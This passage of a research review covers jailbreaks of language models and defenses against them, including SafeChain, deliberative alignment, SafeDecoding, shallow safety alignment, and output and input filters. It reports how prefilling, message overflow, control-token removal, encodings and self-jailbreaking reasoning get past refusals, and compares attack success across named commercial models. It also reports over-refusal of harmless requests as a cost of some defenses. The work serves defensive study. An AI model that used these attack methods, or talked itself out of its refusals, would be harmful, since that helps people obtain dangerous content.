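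These experiments count against a simple version of the argument from form, because replacing one sentence in a reasoning trace changed the result while the form stayed the same. Yong and Bach point out that the experiments also offer an explanation for why SafeChain's empty trace helped, because a model that writes no reasoning cannot reason its way into complying. But the experiments do not explain why the extended trace helped, since more reasoning also gives the model more chances to find an excuse.

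*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* proposes another explanation, that reasoning training masks the original model's safety mechanisms while strengthening its new abilities. The masked mechanisms would survive and could in principle be reactivated. This explanation also fits the high scores under an empty trace, and it does not assume that long responses are unfamiliar.

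### Safety examples that include reasoning

If refusals fail because safety training contained only short answers, developers could add examples with long reasoning. Jiang and colleagues built the SafeChain dataset for this purpose. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, had R1-70B respond to each five times, and kept an instruction only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe. They chose one response at random for each remaining instruction. The resulting 40,000 examples include about 22,000 harmless requests, some of which look like harmful ones, to discourage the model from refusing too much.

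For comparison, Jiang and coauthors paired SafeChain's instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, which contain no long reasoning. These answers averaged 250 tokens, compared with 1,049 in SafeChain. They fine-tuned R1-7B and R1-8B on each dataset.

| Model and training data | StrongReject, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% | 83.4% |
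| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% | 79.4% |
| R1-7B, SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% | 83.6% |
| R1-8B | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% | 86.6% |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% | 70.0% |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% | 83.2% |

SafeChain largely preserved the models' performance on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and MATH-500, a mathematics test, but it improved their safety much less than the GPT-3.5 answers did. The GPT-3.5 answers made both models safe on nearly all requests but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. They also raised R1-7B's refusal rate on XSTest, a test for excessive caution, from 3.2% to 8.4%, compared with 4.4% after SafeChain.

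This result fits poorly with the argument from form, under which refusals learned as long reasoning should work best in a model that reasons at length. The argument could still hold if the short answers taught the models to stop reasoning, so that they no longer produced the form in which refusals had failed. That would explain both the high safety scores and the loss on programming problems. Jiang and colleagues instead credit GPT-3.5's strict moderation for the higher safety scores. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the two datasets differ both in form and in who wrote the responses.

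Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off but disputed the claim that SafeChain preserves ability. They trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain, and separately on 1,000 examples with a short, fixed reasoning trace followed by a refusal. Training on SafeChain cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%, but lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 56.3%. Training on the short refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the original Qwen model scored before any reasoning training.

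The disagreement over SafeChain may come from how each group used it. Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, for five passes, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, more than half of it harmless, for two. The starting model also seems to matter. Training a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on SafeChain lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because another R1 model had written the data, so it was already close to what this model would write. But the safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

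They named this loss of ability the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change in reasoning performance,

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is performance on reasoning tasks, θ₀ stands for the model before safety training and θ for the model after it. A negative Δ means that the model has paid a tax. *SAVeR²* tries to avoid one by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting requests of moderate difficulty and rewarding responses that pass automatic checks. Longer safety reasoning is not necessarily better for this purpose. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which safety examples with shorter traces gave a better balance between safety and reasoning.

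The tax may also be avoidable with very little data. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples that included reasoning into the 1,000 problems used to train a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, instead of adding a separate safety training stage afterwards. Fifty such examples were enough for the model to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on two reasoning tests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, but the model refused anyway.

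### Training models to reason about safety rules

OpenAI was already using reasoning to strengthen refusals when SafeChain appeared. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes the four-step method OpenAI used to train its o-series models to recall written safety rules and apply them in the reasoning trace.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
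2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety rules, collect responses whose traces refer to those rules, and then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns both the rules and how to reason about them.
4. Use reinforcement learning, in which a separate model that can see the rules scores the responses.

Ordinary refusal training makes a model infer the rules from examples of what to refuse, which OpenAI argues is inefficient and leads to badly placed boundaries. OpenAI reports that o1, trained by the new method, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalized strongly to out-of-distribution cases.

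OpenAI's main example is a request for help evading the police, written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the request, recognizes that its rules forbid it, and declines. Wei and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-4's ability to read an encoding made it more vulnerable to encoded requests. Here the same ability helped o1 refuse, perhaps because it translated the request into plain English before deciding how to respond. If so, long reasoning could repair the failure that ArtPrompt exploited, provided the model has learned to check the decoded request against its rules. But OpenAI chose the example, so it shows only that o1 can refuse an encoded request in this way.

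Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) trains models to reason through each request according to set guidelines, aiming to generalize better to unfamiliar attacks than plain refusal training does. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require the model to reason about safety before it answers, but give it no written examples of such reasoning. They reward only the format, the final decision, and helpfulness on harmless requests. They report better resistance to unseen jailbreaks after fewer than 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

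Small models that learn to reason about safety from larger ones still refuse inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models this way and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. On many requests that the models had first answered unsafely, they answered safely more than half the time. Unsafe responses also resembled the original model's internal activity more closely than safe ones did, which suggests that the older behavior had survived the training. Choosing the response least like the original model lowered attack success rates by 28–35% on average across three tests, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

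## The group's decoding defence and the explanation from shallow alignment

Poovendran's group has worked on defenses as well as attacks. In early 2024, Xu, Jiang and colleagues developed SafeDecoding, a defense that changes only how a model chooses the first words of its reply. Later that year, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary safety training also acts mainly on the first few words, and that this explains many jailbreaks. Their explanation, called shallow safety alignment, is the main alternative to the argument from form.

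Jiang also co-wrote two papers on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants to change a model's behavior. BadChain plants one by adding a false reasoning step to the worked examples in a prompt. CleanGen defends against backdoors by comparing a suspect model with a second model during generation and replacing suspicious tokens. Neither paper affects the argument from form, which concerns gaps in refusal training rather than triggers added by an attacker.

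### Choosing safer first tokens

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that even when a jailbreak succeeds and the most probable next token begins a harmful answer, tokens that begin a refusal are still among the most likely alternatives. Their method raises the probability of those tokens.

1. Ask the model 36 harmful questions, twice each, and keep the replies that GPT-4 classifies as refusals.
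2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those refusals, which takes less than a minute.
3. When a user sends a request, have the original and the copy each compute probabilities for the next token, and consider only tokens that rank highly in both.
4. Give each of these tokens a new score that favors the ones the copy prefers, and choose from the new scores.
5. After two tokens, let the original model write the rest by itself.

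The new score for a token x is

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability and p′ the copy's. The software then rescales the scores to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Xu and colleagues used 3. The following probabilities are invented to show the effect.

| Next token | Original | Copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a harmful answer | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
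| Begins a refusal | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In this example, even the copy is slightly more likely to comply than to refuse, but the combined scores strongly favor refusal because the formula amplifies whatever the safety tuning changed.

Six published attacks succeeded against Vicuna in 40% to 100% of cases without the defense and in 0% to 9% with it. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, and each token took 7% longer to generate. The safety-tuned copy scored only 3.46 when used alone because it often refused harmless requests. Limiting the correction to two tokens avoids most of that loss.

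SafeDecoding can do less when a model has little tendency to refuse. On Dolphin, an uncensored model, DeepInception succeeded every time with or without the defense. Xu and colleagues also report that 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, began by refusing and then complied, though they call such cases rare. They did not test ArtPrompt, so their results don't show whether the method helps when the request contains a word drawn in ASCII art.

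### SafeDecoding against ChatBug

Jiang and colleagues later tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna against the ChatBug attacks. Each cell again gives the share of replies without a refusal, then the share judged harmful.

| Input | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Usual template | 5.6% / 3.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| ChatML | 52.3% / 37.9% | 5.0% / 3.3% |
| No control tokens | 90.6% / 40.4% | 75.4% / 55.0% |
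| Message overflow, fixed opening | 98.5% / 89.4% | 96.2% / 90.0% |
| Message overflow, tailored opening | 90.4% / 88.5% | 56.3% / 83.7% |

SafeDecoding almost eliminated harmful replies under ChatML but barely reduced them under message overflow. This is probably because the attacker has already written the tokens SafeDecoding would have corrected, though the experiment did not test this directly. SafeDecoding still adjusts the next two tokens, but the copy learned to refuse at the start of a reply and may have only a weak tendency to refuse in the middle of one.

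The tailored openings led to more refusal phrases but only slightly less harm. At least 27% of the replies must have contained a refusal phrase and still been harmful, so getting the model to produce such a phrase partway through often did not prevent a harmful reply.

Without control tokens, harmful replies and refusals both became more common. The copy had learned from complete questions and answers, so it may have made Vicuna more likely to treat the bare text as a question and less likely to drift off topic. Adding reminders, a simpler defense, cut harmful replies in this setting to 16.3%. The reminder may have helped by identifying the model as an assistant, as the missing markers normally would, but it also told the model to avoid harm. SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.28 to 5.93 in these tests, a larger drop than Xu and colleagues had found.

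### Measuring the depth of safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, define shallow safety alignment as training that changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of its output. To measure this, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer them. They fed each answer, token by token, to a safety-trained model and to the pretrained model behind it, and compared the two models' predictions at every position k:

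Dₖ = Σᵥ a(v) log [a(v) / b(v)]

Here a(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v after reading the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and b(v) is the pretrained model's probability. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. So after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, a safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

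Opening with a refusal also makes a model without safety training look fairly safe. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the experimenters began its reply with a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce safe behavior by teaching the model only how to begin its replies. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful text later in the reply, so the training rarely penalizes such text.

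To deepen the training, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They added ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama-2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
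| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Further fine-tuning could still weaken the safeguards. After training on 100 harmful examples, the deepened model answered 55.2% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the original. Qi and colleagues had to start from a model that Meta had already safety-trained, because Meta has not released its safety data. They do not claim that shallow alignment explains every jailbreak. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, co-author Prateek Mittal says deep alignment is necessary for stronger defenses but not sufficient.

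### Depth and form compared

Shallow alignment explains message overflow well. The attacker writes the start of the reply, where safety training changed the model most, and the model continues from a point where the training changed little. This also explains why SafeDecoding failed against prefilled text while the deeper training succeeded. SafeDecoding taught refusal only at the start of a reply, but the deeper training also taught it later in the reply.

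One could defend the argument from form by counting a half-written harmful reply as an unfamiliar form. Some of Qi and colleagues' additional runs support this. A model trained to recover from at most 5 harmful tokens complied 3.0% of the time after 5 tokens, but 41.8% after 40. A model trained on up to 100 tokens complied 4.5% of the time after 40 tokens and 6.7% after 160, more than it had seen in training. On this reading, shallow alignment is one result of narrow training data, and the two explanations are compatible.

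Attacks that use ASCII art are harder to explain by shallow alignment. ArtPrompt does not supply the start of the reply, so the model begins where its safety training is strongest, yet it often fails to refuse. Something about the request must have kept the training from taking effect. Shallow alignment can explain why the model didn't stop later. In Jiang and colleagues' example, GPT-4 spelled out the dangerous word in plain letters in its own reply, and a model trained to refuse partway through might have stopped at that point.

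Qi and colleagues did not test ArtPrompt, but they tested Code Attack, which hides a request in computer code. The deeper training reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 82.5% to 53.5%, so it helped against an unfamiliar kind of input, though the attack still worked more than half the time.

The evidence on missing control tokens is mixed. Depth can explain the failure if the model learned to refuse at the start of an assistant's turn, since no such turn begins without markers. On the argument from form, refusals depend on the markers themselves. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) bears on both explanations. It inserted the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of replies and examined the model's internal activity there. Activity at the markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones much better than activity at ordinary tokens, and did so more clearly as the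 reply went on. The model's activity evidently reflects harm well beyond the first few tokens, even if this doesn't change its reply. The clearer signal at the markers also fits Leong and colleagues' finding about the template.

Removing the markers also seems to do more than skip the opening of a refusal. Jiang and colleagues combined ChatBug with GPTFuzzer, which generates prompts by altering existing jailbreaks. GPTFuzzer alone produced harmful replies from Llama-2 in 7.3% of cases. Adding message overflow raised this to 24.0% or 41.7%, depending on the opening, while removing the markers raised it to 83.3%. With plain requests, message overflow was the more effective method, producing harmful replies in 20.8% to 36.4% of cases, compared with 12.7% for removing the markers. This order would probably not change if both methods only got the model past its first few tokens.

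Neither explanation accounts for all of SafeChain's results. Shallow alignment predicts that refusals are strongest at the start of a reply, so it can explain why an empty reasoning trace helps, since that moves the answer back to the start, but not why a longer trace also helps. Shallow alignment also suggests how training on harmless reasoning problems could weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmless summaries, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten training steps. The summaries started differently from the model's usual replies, so the training made its largest changes to the first tokens, where the refusals were. Qi and colleagues suspect that this caused the rise. Training on reasoning traces might weaken refusals in the same way, because they also start differently from ordinary answers.

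### Later work on depth

Several later papers support the idea that safety depends on a small part of a model's output, though they don't all agree that this part is the beginning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified 50 tokens that a safety-trained Qwen model favored more than its pretrained version did. Raising the scores of those tokens throughout the reply cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens had no such effect. This method resembles SafeDecoding without the two-token limit, and it too might make the model refuse harmless requests. Blocking the 50 tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid giving harmful answers.

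*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages produced deeper effects than a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies, its measure of how strongly the model suppressed the text averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better. But the unsafe replies came from test data similar to the training data, so the measurement doesn't show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar forms of input.

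*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that training stays shallow because a language model tends to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. If the first tokens settle the direction, most of the training signal goes to them. *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* treats shallow alignment as a special case of a wider problem, in which inserting a few tokens at any point in a reply can substantially change how safe the rest is. Yong and Bach's experiments on single sentences in reasoning traces fit that view.

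Refusal training may also build on refusals that pretraining already produces. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that three pretrained models refused 15.6% to 48.0% of harmful requests before any safety training. Disabling components that made up less than 1% of each model ended these refusals. If pretraining supplies part of the mechanism, some refusals could carry over to forms that the safety data never contained. This may be one reason GPT-4 refused most of the Base64 requests in 2023.

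### How newer models respond

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025. In one comparison, they placed the same misleading text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, changing only its position relative to the control tokens. When models reasoned at length, the strongest version of the text raised average attack success by 2.8 percentage points in the user's message and by 34.6 at the start of the reply. When they did not, the increases were 5.0 and 41.4 points. Li and colleagues think one cause is that safety training teaches models to judge what a user writes but not what is already in their own reply, which is close to the argument from form.

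The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason before answering. Text placed at the start of GPT-OSS-120B's reply produced harmful responses to as many as 35.2% of AdvBench requests when the model answered without long reasoning, and to 0% when it reasoned. On another test without any such text, however, four models that can answer with or without long reasoning gave unsafe responses more often with it (16.3%) than without it (9.3%). Only 10.8% of the final answers given after long reasoning were unsafe, so part of the gap came from unsafe reasoning traces.

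Base64-encoded prompts still raised attack success more than fourfold on both Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-20B. Some of these prompts also used other tactics, so the increase is not all due to the encoding. Of the 56 jailbreak techniques in the study, role-play, prompt injection and GCG worked best.

Li and colleagues also tried supplying commercial models with the start of their reply, by whatever means each company's service allowed. The table gives attack success on AdvBench.

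| Model | Ordinary request | With text at the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text completion | 40.58% | 93.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reply prefilling | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77% | 83.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |

They warn that services which let users write the start of a reply, or send raw text for completion, have a significant security vulnerability. The low scores may be misleading, because some services may not treat the supplied text as the beginning of the model's own reply. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did support prefilling and still gave few harmful responses, whereas ChatBug's openings had worked far more often on Claude 3 Opus. The two studies used different openings and judges, but the contrast suggests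 that developers can largely fix this failure. All of these models predate the leading systems of late 2026.

### Filters outside the model

Grok's score was low partly because a separate safety mechanism returned an error instead of a reply. Filters like this don't rely on the model's own refusals. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts and replies, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. An output filter has an advantage against all of the attacks in Jiang's papers because it can detect a harmful answer in plain English however strange the request looks. An encoded answer would be harder to catch.

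Filters on the input can have the same weakness as refusal training. Xu and colleagues used SafeDecoding's safety-tuned copy to classify requests. This filter reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88% to 8%, but AutoDAN's only from 88% to 70%, and it missed nearly all the DeepInception prompts. The copy was less dependable as a classifier than in SafeDecoding itself, which used its token probabilities to stop almost all of these attacks.

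A poor output filter can also make a model useless. When Llama-2 checked its own replies for harm, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, apparently because it flagged many harmless replies. Purpose-built classifiers do better but still make mistakes. Li and colleagues found that their classifier, Qwen3Guard, sometimes flagged a reasoning trace as unsafe because it discussed a harmful request, even though the model went on to refuse.

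In 2024, Jiang and colleagues expected that filters could stop ChatBug effectively, but said that developers used them less often than other defenses because filters cause delays and false alarms. Filters also protect only the services that run them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out.
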